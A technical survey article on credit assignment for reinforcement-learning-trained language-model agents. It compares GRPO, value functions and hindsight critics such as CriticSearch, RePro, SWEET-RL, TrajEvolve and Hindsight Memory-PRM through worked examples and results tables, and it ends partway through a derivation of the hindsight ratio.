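# Hindsight critics for training language-model agents

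## How agents learn from one final reward, and what a critic adds

A hindsight critic is a model that judges the individual actions of a language-model agent after reading how the agent's attempt turned out. Researchers use such critics in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. When a single score arrives after dozens of actions, researchers need a way to decide how much each action contributed to it. This problem, called credit assignment, is much older than language models.

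An agent works in a loop. The language model writes an action, such as a search query, a click or a piece of code. The environment (a web shop, a code repository, a set of phone apps) carries the action out and returns text describing the result, which the model reads before it writes the next action. The loop runs until the model ends it or exhausts its budget. One action with the environment's reply makes a turn, and the full record of an attempt is a trajectory. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as

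$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

where $o_0$ is the task prompt, every later $o$ is a reply from the environment and every $a$ is an output of the agent. Each $a$ is itself a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, so a single action may hold several hundred tokens of reasoning and one line of code.

The outcome reward is the score an agent gets at the end of a task. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps. Unit tests check the state the agent leaves the apps in, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. An agent that does 39 things right and the fortieth wrong therefore gets the same reward as an agent that does nothing.

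### From the reward to a change in the model

The model in training goes by the name of policy, because the mathematics treats it as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Most methods for training agents adjust that rule by some version of one formula, the policy gradient, which *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) gives in roughly this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_0, a_0)\, g_0 + A(s_1, a_1)\, g_1 + \dots + A(s_T, a_T)\, g_T\big], \quad \text{where } g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

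Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy those weights produce, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the policy earns. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over trajectories $\tau$ that the policy generates. The sum runs over the turns $t$ of a trajectory, $s_t$ is the situation the agent faces at turn $t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action $a_t$ that the agent took. The term $g_t$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would make this action more likely. The number $A(s_t, a_t)$ multiplies $g_t$. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that a positive multiplier makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

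That number is the advantage, and its definition is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average final reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its usual policy. $V(s)$ is the average final reward from $s$ over everything the policy might do next. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. The trainer uses $V(s)$ as a baseline, subtracting it from the reward to reduce noise. This leaves the average update unchanged because the same amount is subtracted for every action available in $s$.

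Nobody knows $Q$ or $V$ exactly, so training methods differ mostly in how they estimate them. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict $V$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which dealt with mathematics problems and not with agents, introduced a cheaper substitute, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It gave two reasons for dropping the second model. Such a model is usually about as large as the policy, and when only the last token earns a reward it is hard to train a predictor that is accurate at every token before it. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$:

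$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The index $i$ counts attempts. No $t$ appears on the right-hand side, so every turn of attempt $i$, and every token the agent wrote in it, receives the same $A_i$. *ProAS* (2026) confirms this by working through the gradient and calls it the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". The update excludes text from the environment; *CriticSearch* (2025), for instance, masks out search results. Credit is exactly uniform when the policy learns only from attempts that its current weights produced. With older attempts, correction factors vary a little from step to step, but they measure how far the policy has moved, not which step helped.

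### A shopping agent

Suppose an agent has to buy a particular item in an online shop. It searches, opens a wrong item, opens the right item and buys it, for a reward of 1. Three more attempts at the same task score 1, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean of the four rewards from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Both are 0.5, so the two successes get +1 and the two failures get −1. Every turn in the first attempt gets +1, including the wrong click, while a flawless search at the start of a failed attempt gets −1. Some versions, including the one in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), don't divide by the standard deviation. They would give +0.5 to every turn in a successful attempt and −0.5 to every turn in a failed one.

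This example uses invented but consistent numbers to show what the true advantages might look like. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and always starts with the same search, so its chance of success is still 0.5 afterwards. Opening the wrong item lowers that chance to 0.3, opening the right one raises it to 0.9, and buying the right one makes success certain.

| Turn | Chance of success before | Chance after | True advantage | GRPO |
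|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Opens the wrong item | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Opens the right item | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | +1 |
| Buys it | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | +1 |

GRPO gives the wrong click the wrong sign here, but its average over many attempts has the correct sign. Attempts that contain this click succeed 30% of the time, so the click gets +1 in 30% of them and −1 in the other 70%, an average of −0.4. This equals the true advantage of −0.2 divided by the standard deviation of 0.5. Because the signal is noisy, with these numbers it takes about 21 attempts containing the click before its average is two standard errors from zero. Much of the disagreement over critics is about whether it is better to run those extra attempts or to use a model that can identify the mistake from a single attempt.

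### Why one score informs less as turns multiply

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to answers of at most 1,024 tokens, but agents now produce far more. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a range of 5 to 20 turns for shopping tasks in the simulated store WebShop and household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, which are at the short end for agent tasks. The 32,370 completed runs used in *Interlock* (2026) averaged 27.6 turns, 42.1 tool calls and about 84,300 tokens, and one in twenty took more than 51 turns. On SWE-Bench, where agents repair bugs in real software, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found medians of 39 to 42 turns for a model with 30 billion parameters and 70 to 74 for one with 550 billion. The training corpora in *TrajLong* (2026) average 82,600 tokens per coding trajectory and 65,900 per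 search trajectory.

The longest runs are ten times longer. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software projects in which one attempt takes hours, hundreds of calls to the model and around a million tokens, counting the same context each time the model rereads it.

One pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 5% success rate, it carries about 0.29 bits. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* therefore estimates that frontier tasks yield less than one bit per million generated tokens. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't account for how useful each bit is, and it predicts worse results than trainers get. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes first accepting the argument and then finding the continuing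 success of RL training mysterious.

Noise in the gradient is the more direct problem. The update for a whole trajectory is the reward minus the baseline, multiplied by a sum with one term per step. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the growth of that sum's variance to a random walk, and adds that the late reward then scales every step by the same noisy number. Under simplifying assumptions, *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) finds that this part of the variance grows about linearly with the number of steps. It is less clear how far to trust such rules. Zhang's survey estimates at one point that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than at one. Later it says, more safely, that no multiplier based on length alone applies universally, because the variance also depends on the baseline, on how the terms correlate and on which trajectories the policy produces.

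Two mechanisms are easier to specify. The first applies to tasks in which every step has to succeed. *h1* (2025) derives that, for long chains of such steps, the signal-to-noise ratio for any single step is proportional to the number of sampled attempts times the success rate of the whole chain. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in 35% of attempts and forty steps in about 1.5%. The signal-to-noise ratio for step three falls by the same factor, even though step three is no harder. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, as the shopping agent did, so their decline is more gradual.

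The other mechanism concerns the baseline. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, point out that GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline for every turn, although it estimates the chance of success only at the start of the task. That chance rises sharply after a good search and falls sharply after a bad one. They show that a poor baseline adds variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the best baseline, which $V(s)$ approximates reasonably well. For example, if a shopping attempt has fallen to a 10% chance of success, a baseline of 0.5 is off by 0.4, which squares to 0.16. Using no baseline would be off by only 0.1, which squares to 0.01. In an experiment with a search agent, Jiang and colleagues measured this mismatch and found that it can grow large as they allow more turns. Later actions also add noise, since a correct search can still end in a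 reward of 0 if the agent makes a serious mistake ten turns later.

A group can also contain no signal whatever. If all $G$ attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For a task on which each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, Pu and colleagues give the chance of a mixed group of $n$ attempts as

$$P_{\mathrm{sig}}(p,n) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

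With $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success is 34% for eight attempts and 81% for 32. When only one of 32 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +5.6, against −0.18 for each failure, so everything in that trajectory, including any detours, dominates the update.

### What a critic may read

A critic is any model that evaluates the policy's actions or situations during training, after which the agent no longer needs it. Critics differ in size, training and the form of their judgments, but the most useful way to distinguish them is by what they are allowed to read when they judge a turn.

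A value function, trained on the policy's own attempts, predicts the final reward from the trajectory so far. After the wrong click, a good value function would lower its prediction from 0.5 to 0.3, and that drop is the negative credit the click should receive. The prediction is based on how similar attempts tended to end, so it doesn't require the outcome of this one.

A privileged critic also receives information that the trainer has but the agent doesn't, such as a reference answer or the internal state of the environment. In the shop, its input might include the catalogue number of the correct item, so it could mark the click as wrong as soon as it happened.

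A hindsight critic's input includes what happened after the action it is judging. Here, the agent left the first item's page, opened another and bought that item, so the critic can infer that the first click was a detour. The input also shows that the purchase succeeded, which can mislead the critic. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to distinguish an action that contributed to it from one that was merely lucky.

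Many systems let the critic see both the later turns and the correct answer. Zhang describes the critic in *CriticSearch* as a language model with fixed weights that reads the full trajectory and the correct answer. When such a critic helps, the gain may come from the later turns, the answer or both, and finding out which requires an experiment that removes one of them.

A pass-or-fail reward gives these critics at most one bit, so anything more they add comes from other sources. A value function pools the outcomes of many earlier attempts, and a privileged critic uses facts hidden from the agent. A language model that grades a finished trajectory uses what it learned before the agent's training began. It may know, for example, that a page for a blue kettle doesn't help someone shopping for a red one, but its grades are limited by the quality of that knowledge.

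### The main positions

Advocates of hindsight critics hold that a finished trajectory usually shows which turns mattered, so reading it is the least resource-intensive way to assign credit to each one. *CriticSearch* uses a language model to read the trajectory. Jiang and colleagues instead compare what the agent does in general with what it does in successful attempts, grouping actions by meaning so that two wordings of the same query count as one. *AgentOPSD* (2026) takes a related approach, using as evidence the difference between the probabilities the model gives an action with and without privileged information.

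Defenders of value functions reply that a critic should learn from the actual results of the policy being trained, and that the earlier difficulties were engineering problems. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) use one attempt per task with a trained value function. They report better results than GRPO on coding and mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

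Other work measures credit by experiment. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* restarts the agent from the start and end of a chosen stretch of the trajectory and compares how often it succeeds from each point. This comes closest to the definition of the advantage, but it requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues note that the agent software they train with has no general way to pause and resume a live run.

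Finally, Pu and colleagues argue most directly that enough sampled attempts make a critic unnecessary. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks with the outcome reward alone and 32 attempts per task. The agent completed 79.5% of the tasks in the benchmark's standard test set, against 22.8% for the untrained model under the same limits. When allowed more turns and tokens at test time, it reached 86.9% and, in February 2026, the top of the public leaderboard. Cutting the group from 32 attempts to eight lowered the score by 16.4 points. Training at the largest scale also lends the view some support. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on attempts of 700,000 tokens using group comparisons and no value function, and raised its score on a test of building whole code repositories from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps.

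These results show that critic-free training can work on long tasks, though the arguments about noise might suggest otherwise. They don't show that a critic would have been useless. The AppWorld run used 2,880 attempts per training step, about 259,000 in all. The version with eight attempts per task used only a quarter as many, so its drop in performance combines the effects of smaller groups and less data. Pu and colleagues also tested a denser reward, which lowered performance slightly, by 1.8 points. But that reward was the fraction of unit tests passed at the end of the attempt, so every turn still shared a single number.

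## Language models that grade each turn of a finished trajectory

The simplest hindsight critic is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. The trainer gives it the task, the finished trajectory and often the correct answer, and asks which turns helped. The argument for this is that it's easier to grade a turn afterwards than to choose it at the time. An agent writing a search query has to guess what the search engine will return. The grader has the returned documents and the agent's next query, which may repeat the first almost word for word. If the prompt also contains the correct answer, much of the grading is checking whether that answer, or a fact leading to it, appeared in the documents. So a model that couldn't complete the task reliably may still grade attempts at it quite well.

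Such a grader also needs no training. A value function needs many of the policy's own attempts before its predictions are useful, whereas a prompted model can grade from the first training step. There is some evidence that training can even make a grader worse. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions, on which graders trained for the task did worse than prompted language models on problems unlike those the graders were trained on. The paper's own step scores come from a general-purpose decision model that returns probabilities instead of text and is used without further training.

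### CriticSearch: a Good or Bad for every search

*CriticSearch* trains Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, such as which of two film-makers started working first. The agent can search up to four times before answering, and each search returns three documents. The critic is a frozen, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size. It reads the question, the whole trajectory and the reference answer, writes an analysis, and then labels every search Good or Bad.

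Under the grading prompt, a search is Good if it contributed to the answer or gave partly useful information. It is Bad if it repeated an earlier search, returned redundant material, led in the wrong direction or went wrong because its wording was unclear. The prompt excludes the final answer from grading because the outcome reward already covers it.

The trainer turns each label into a number $r_t$, 1 for Good and 0 for Bad, and combines it with the GRPO advantage in two steps:

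$$A^{\text{turn}}_t = \frac{r_t}{r_1 + \dots + r_T + \varepsilon}, \qquad A_t = \alpha A^{\text{turn}}_t + (1-\alpha)\,A^{\text{GRPO}}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when every label is Bad. Because the Good turns of an attempt share a total credit of 1, an agent can't get more credit by adding extra searches. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the critic counts. Of the values tried (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), 0.25 gave the best final agents, although larger values sped up early training.

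Take the shopping agent again, and suppose the critic grades all four turns, including the purchase, as Good, Bad, Good, Good. Each Good turn has a turn-level advantage of 1/3 and the wrong click has 0. The GRPO advantage of the attempt was +1, so with $\alpha = 0.25$ the Good turns get

$$0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.75 \times 1 \approx 0.83,$$

and the wrong click gets $0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$. The critic has identified the mistake correctly, and training still reinforces it, about nine tenths as strongly as the good turns. This follows from the formula, whatever the quality of the critic. The turn-level term is never negative, so it can't reverse the sign of a success. In a failed attempt with a GRPO advantage of −1, a search that was the only Good turn gets −0.5 and everything else gets −0.75, so the agent also becomes less likely to repeat its one good search.

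The labels still have an effect, because their average effect depends on the difference between the actions available in a situation, which is 0.08 here. That is small next to the outcome signal, which pushes the wrong click down by 0.4 on average, or 0.3 after weighting. But the outcome signal is noisy and must be averaged over many attempts, while the critic adds its 0.08 every time it grades correctly. The critic also provides a signal when all attempts in a group fail and the GRPO advantage is zero.

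### What the critic added

*CriticSearch* most prominently compares its results with those of published search agents. At 3 billion parameters, CriticSearch averages 34.3% exact matches with the reference answer across four question sets, against 29.6% for the best published agent. But the same training without a critic reaches 31.0%, so the critic's effect is better judged by comparing runs that differ only in the critic. The agents trained on one of the four question sets, HotpotQA.

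| Policy | Critic | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 38.1 | 39.0 | 14.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| 3B | 3B | 41.4 | 40.9 | 18.0 | 36.8 | 34.3 |
| 3B | 30B | 41.9 | 42.4 | 18.6 | 43.2 | 36.5 |
| 7B | None | 41.8 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| 7B | 7B, without the answer | 44.9 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 7B | 44.2 | 42.8 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 38.4 |
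| 7B | 30B | 46.1 | 43.2 | 20.5 | 40.8 | 37.7 |

A critic no larger than the policy raises the average score by about three points for both the 3B and 7B policies. The paper concludes that a larger critic helps even more. This is true for the 3B policy, but with the 7B policy the larger critic lowers the average slightly, from 38.4 to 37.7. The whole drop comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and the two agents differ there by eight answers. The 7B average therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion, but the conclusion may well be right, since the larger critic does better on the other three sets.

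Bamboogle also distorts the test of whether the critic needs the correct answer. With Bamboogle included, hiding the answer from the critic lowers the average from 38.4 to 36.6, which would mean that more than half of the critic's benefit came from the answer. Without Bamboogle, the average is 33.5 with no critic, 34.9 with a critic that can't see the answer and 35.5 with the full critic, so most of the benefit remains when the answer is hidden. In both cases, reading the finished trajectory helped somewhat without the answer. The experiment doesn't include a critic that has the answer but can't see the later turns, so it doesn't show how much hindsight adds once the critic has the answer.

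The critic also delays a breakdown in training. With the outcome reward alone, performance collapses after about 400 steps, as the policy drifts far from the initial model. With the critic, training stays stable and scores keep rising. *CriticSearch* argues that the outcome reward causes the collapse by rewarding every search in a successful attempt, including pointless ones, until the agent's behaviour degenerates. That is plausible, but the only evidence is that the curves move together. The collapse also makes the scores in the table harder to compare, because they come from step 800 or from the last checkpoint before a collapse. The runs without a critic may have had only half as much useful training, so the three-point gain could reflect longer training as well as better credit assignment.

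### An agent that reassesses its own progress

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, do without a separate grader. In their method, RePro, the agent states at every turn what percentage of the task it has completed, and then acts. After the episode, a prompt shows it the whole trajectory, its earlier estimates and the outcome, and asks for a revised series $p_1, \dots, p_T$. Each turn except the last earns a reward for the progress that followed it:

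$$r_t = \beta\,(p_{t+1} - p_t), \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

Two further rewards, together worth up to 0.5 per attempt, encourage the agent to match its running estimates to the revised ones. All of these rewards feed into GiGPO, a method related to GRPO that also compares actions taken from identical states in different attempts.

If the shopping agent's revised estimates before its four turns are 0%, 30%, 30% and 80%, the search earns 0.03, the wrong click 0 and the right click 0.05. The wrong click would be penalized only if the estimate fell, but under the prompt's guidance, values "should generally be non-decreasing". The progress rewards for a whole attempt add up to at most 0.1, while Ma and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if its final reward is at least 9. With their discount factor of 0.95, one turn of delay reduces a reward of 10 by 0.5, so discounting already penalizes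 a detour more than the progress rewards can.

RePro still improved results substantially on WebShop. Average success over ten late checkpoints rose from 67.2% to 76.1% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 68.2% to 79.7% at 3 billion and from 74.7% to 80.5% at 7 billion. The baseline was GiGPO with the agent prompted to give running estimates but not rewarded for them. Roughly half of the gain over plain GiGPO comes from a warm-up phase, in which the agent imitates successful attempts annotated by the larger model DeepSeek-V4. At their best checkpoints, the three sizes reached 68.0%, 71.9% and 74.2% with plain GiGPO, 75.0%, 78.9% and 79.7% with the warm-up added, and 81.6%, 83.6% and 84.4% with the full method. On ALFWorld, the 7B model averaged 97.5% with RePro, about the same as the 97.8% it averaged with a control that only penalized badly formatted estimates.

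The progress rewards are so small that the agents may have improved partly by learning to keep a better running estimate of their progress, which they write down before each action. A pilot study by Ma and colleagues suggests the same. When they asked two untrained agents, built on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.1, to estimate their progress before acting in WebShop, success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% and from 42.8% to 36.3%, respectively. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the agents also saw example trajectories that the same model had annotated with hindsight. Examples with random percentages and invented reasons gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so the content of the annotations added about two points, or five of the 256 test tasks.

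The paper compares running and retrospective estimates by measuring how much higher each is, averaged over the turns, for attempts that eventually succeed than for attempts that fail. The gap is between 0 and 2 percentage points for the baseline's running estimates, and 6, 32 and 19 points for RePro's retrospective estimates at the three model sizes. But the retrospective prompt includes the outcome and an instruction that the last value should be near 100 after a success. A wide gap therefore doesn't show that the model understands individual turns, since it could come from following the prompt. Good estimates also depend on knowledge of the product. In one case the agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for a dress shirt, put its progress at 100% and bought the wrong item.

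### The case for training the grader

The main argument against an untrained grader is that it may reward what looks like good work instead of what leads to success. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming tasks in which the agent starts with a vague description of a Python function and has to find out what its user wants. It may exchange up to ten messages with the user, who is simulated by a language model that can see the reference code. The agent succeeds if its function passes all ten hidden unit tests. Asking about an edge case can decide the outcome, although the question contains no code.

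Their critic scores a turn by comparing two copies of one language model. One copy is trainable, with probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and the other stays as it was at the start, with probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both read the conversation so far, $o_t$, and the reference solution, $c$. The score of a message $a_t$ with $L$ tokens is the average change in log-probability per token:

$$A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}$$

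Here $a_t^l$ is the message's $l$-th token and $a_t^{<l}$ the tokens before it. Nobody labels individual turns. Training uses pairs of attempts at the same task, one with a higher final reward (marked +) and one with a lower (marked −), and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two totals, multiplied by $\beta$, into a probability that the first attempt is better. The scale factor $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in RePro. The loss is 0.69 when the totals are equal and 0.13 when the better attempt's total is higher by 2 after scaling.

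The critic learns how to divide a total score among an attempt's turns from many pairs of attempts, because a single pair isn't enough to determine the division. The score of a greeting that appears equally often in good and bad attempts rises and falls about equally, while the score of a useful question that appears mostly in good ones keeps rising. To train the agent, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 possible messages at each turn, rank them with the critic, and teach the policy to prefer one from the top half to one from the bottom half. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward.

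The critic reads the trajectory so far and the reference solution but not the later turns, so it is a privileged critic, not a hindsight critic. The outcome is used only in training, where it determines which attempt counts as better. We include this critic because it shows what training can add when the grader already has the reference solution.

Training with the critic raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 22.4% to 40.4%, level with GPT-4o. DPO on whole attempts, without a critic, reached 34.4%. Most of the critic's benefit depended on the reference solution. When the critic didn't have it, the success rate was 31.2%, lower than with DPO alone.

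The form of the critic also mattered. Success fell to 36.2% when a new output layer on top of the language model predicted the score as a number. In a separate test, each critic chose the best of several messages from a fixed agent at every turn. As the number of candidates grew, a conventional value head, trained to predict success from the conversation and the reference solution, improved the agent less than the SWEET-RL critic did. Zhou and colleagues think that predicting a number makes poor use of what a language model learned from predicting text, which leaves the critic weak on new tasks. That may be true at this scale of data, but their web-design agent still beat whole-attempt DPO using a critic with a numerical output layer, which they chose because the reference is an image. The agent won 48.2% of comparisons against GPT-4o's pages, while DPO won 42.8%.

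The same test included a frozen Llama-3.1-8B as judge, given the same reference solution. This judge helped only a little, and its grades often reflected a message's length and format rather than its usefulness. A trained critic, however, needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training samples, the SWEET-RL agent did worse than whole-attempt DPO, and it did better only with more. The full programming set has 15,000 trajectories.

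### Graders trained on hindsight labels

SWEET-RL's critic had to infer the value of each turn from final rewards. In 2026, two groups instead labeled individual steps by removing a step and checking whether the result still held.

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a successful attempt, deletes one step along with any later steps that this makes impossible, and replays the rest in the environment. The deleted steps are redundant if the task still succeeds; otherwise, the step counts as necessary. In the shop, deleting the wrong click leaves a search, the right item and a purchase, which still succeed, so the click is redundant. The procedure can miss some unnecessary steps, depending on the order of the deletions. For example, when an agent leaves a cabinet for no reason and walks back, deleting only the walk back makes the task fail.

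A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters learns these labels from about 2,000 successful attempts and keeps learning while the policy trains. It is a full hindsight critic because it reads the whole trajectory. Replays label the steps in successful attempts, so the trained grader only has to find the first bad step in failed ones, which replays cannot label. On successful attempts, it matched the replay labels for 95% of steps in ALFWorld and 88% in WebShop. Necessary steps get a bonus of 0.5 added to the attempt's advantage. This bonus is six times the difference that CriticSearch's labels made in the shopping example.

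With a 1.5B policy, the method succeeded on 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 71.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 86.7% and 67.2% for GiGPO. It also repairs old attempts, for instance by cutting redundant steps, and trains on the repaired versions. Wen and colleagues found that removing the repairs lowered performance more than removing the credit for individual steps, so better credit was not the main reason for the improvement.

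A more basic limit is that replay can't show whether a step that only gathers information was needed. Deleting such a step doesn't change the state of the environment, so the remaining actions still work even if the agent would never have thought of them without that information. Wen and colleagues therefore mark all such steps as necessary. For a search agent, this rule would mark nearly every turn as necessary, so the labels would be useless.

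*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets around this for one kind of information handling, managing an agent's long-term memory. During a conversation, a Qwen3-8B agent decides about 37 times per episode what to write to memory, what to merge with an existing entry and what to skip. An entry can turn out to be essential thousands of tokens later. After each stretch of conversation, a separate model answers questions using the stored memory, and the system logs which entries that model retrieved and cited. The system then deletes a cited entry and asks the question again. When the original answer was correct, an entry gets 0.3 if the model retrieved it, 0.6 if the model also cited it, and 1 if deleting it made the answer wrong. An entry gets −1 if deleting it turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

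These records serve as direct rewards. Ranked in a similar way, they also serve as training data for a critic with 1.7 billion parameters. The critic failed to learn an earlier training target, a weighted sum of the signals, and its rank correlation with that target never exceeded 0.10. Sorting the operations into ordered tiers worked much better. The finished critic reads only what the agent knew when it made the decision, so hindsight enters only through the training labels. The critic can therefore grade decisions that leave no trace in the logs. About 30 of the 37 decisions are skips, which get immediate positive credit only from the critic.

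The agent correctly answered 77.5% of 975 questions about five held-out conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. Training with GRPO on the outcome alone gave 63.4%, and using a critic trained on sampled continuations, the usual alternative, gave 65.0%. Using retrievals and citations without the deletion test gave 70.2%, so the test added about seven points. Removing the trained critic from the full system lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. To check what the critic had learned, Jia and colleagues deleted the entries it scored highest in a development conversation. This lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 2.1 for deleting random entries. Five conversations is a small sample, but the agent beat the strongest rival system on all five.

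Other graders learn from outcomes with no experiments on individual steps. *HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-4o divide a trajectory into sub-goals and trains a model to score each one, requiring only that the scores add up to the final reward. A second model, which unlike the first reads the later turns, then adjusts how much each sub-goal counts. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a grader label every step of a solution as valid or invalid and then predict whether the whole solution is correct, and it rewards only that prediction. The step labels improve if the grader needs them to predict the outcome, but they can stay wrong if it can guess the outcome from the final line.

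### Frozen or trained

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "frozen", which can describe either a general model that was never trained to grade or a trained grader whose weights no longer change. Jia and colleagues used the second kind for a short run of 214 steps. For a run of 2,400 steps on another memory benchmark, LongMemEval, they updated the grader every 200 steps and reached 79.0%, compared with 76.2% when they left it unchanged. A grader that is good enough at the start can therefore become less useful as the agent changes, although the 2.8-point gap suggests that this happens gradually.

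The test by Zhou and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether to use a general model or a trained one, since both critics used the same base model and the same reference solution. The results clearly favour training. But the frozen critic was a small model from 2024, and it compared possible messages before anyone had replied to them. It therefore couldn't see what happened next, which is the advantage that hindsight grading depends on. The critic in *CriticSearch* does see what happened next, but the tasks involve at most four searches and the results include no trained critic. Nobody has yet given a strong general model and a trained grader the same finished trajectories and compared the resulting agents.

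In *Critic Experience Bank* (2026), a language model labels every step of a finished episode as productive or unproductive, based on what happened later. The system stores each label with the confidence that a fixed critic had given beforehand. When a similar situation comes up, the system adds the old cases to the critic's prompt, so the critic can correct its judgments without any change to its weights. This makes the critic more consistent with the hindsight labels, but the labels are still one model's opinion, and the method helps only if they are good.

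Until someone runs the missing comparison, the sensible choice depends mostly on where trustworthy labels can come from. Deletion tests are easy to run in a household simulator or a memory store, and there even a critic with under two billion parameters learned to give useful grades. A search agent's queries can't be tested this way, so a general model with the correct answer in its prompt is more attractive. *TRACE* (2026) rejects both options, on the grounds that strong judges are expensive and that a trained grader's scores can drift away from whether the final answer is correct. It uses a frozen model to measure how much more predictable the correct answer becomes as the trajectory grows, rather than prompting the model for a grade.

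## Credit from how likely an action looks once the outcome is known

A critic can also work from probabilities instead of grades, by comparing how likely the agent was to take an action with how likely that action looks once the outcome is known. If an action is more common in successful attempts than in attempts generally, it probably helped. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into exact formulas years before anyone applied it to language-model agents. A forerunner, hindsight experience replay (2017), reuses an attempt by treating where the agent ended up as if it had been the goal.

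### The hindsight ratio

Let $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ be the probability that the policy took action $a$ in situation $s$, given that the attempt went on to succeed. Bayes' rule connects it to the policy's ordinary probability $\pi(a \mid s)$:

$$h(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the hindsight ratio:

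$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

Suppose an agent reaches the same situation 100 times and succeeds in 50 of them. It takes a certain action in 20 of the 100 attempts, and 12 of those succeed. The action's chance of success is 0.6, compared with 0.5 overall, so the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The same ratio comes from counting how often the action appears, which is in 24% of the successful attempts (12 of 50) and 20% of all attempts, and 24%/20% = 1.2. The second calculation makes the method attractive because a model that could estimate how typical an action is of success could assign credit from a single trajectory.

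With a reward of 1 or 0, the two chances of success are $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$, so the advantage is $V(s)\,(\rho - 1)$, here 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that the ratio therefore ranks actions in the same situation by their expected reward. It is less useful for comparing actions in different situations, because a ratio of 1.2 means an advantage of 0.1 where the agent succeeds half the time but only 0.01 where it succeeds 5% of the time.

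Harutyunyan and colleagues derive two ways to use the ratio. If $R$ is the final reward and $h$ is now conditioned on that reward, then

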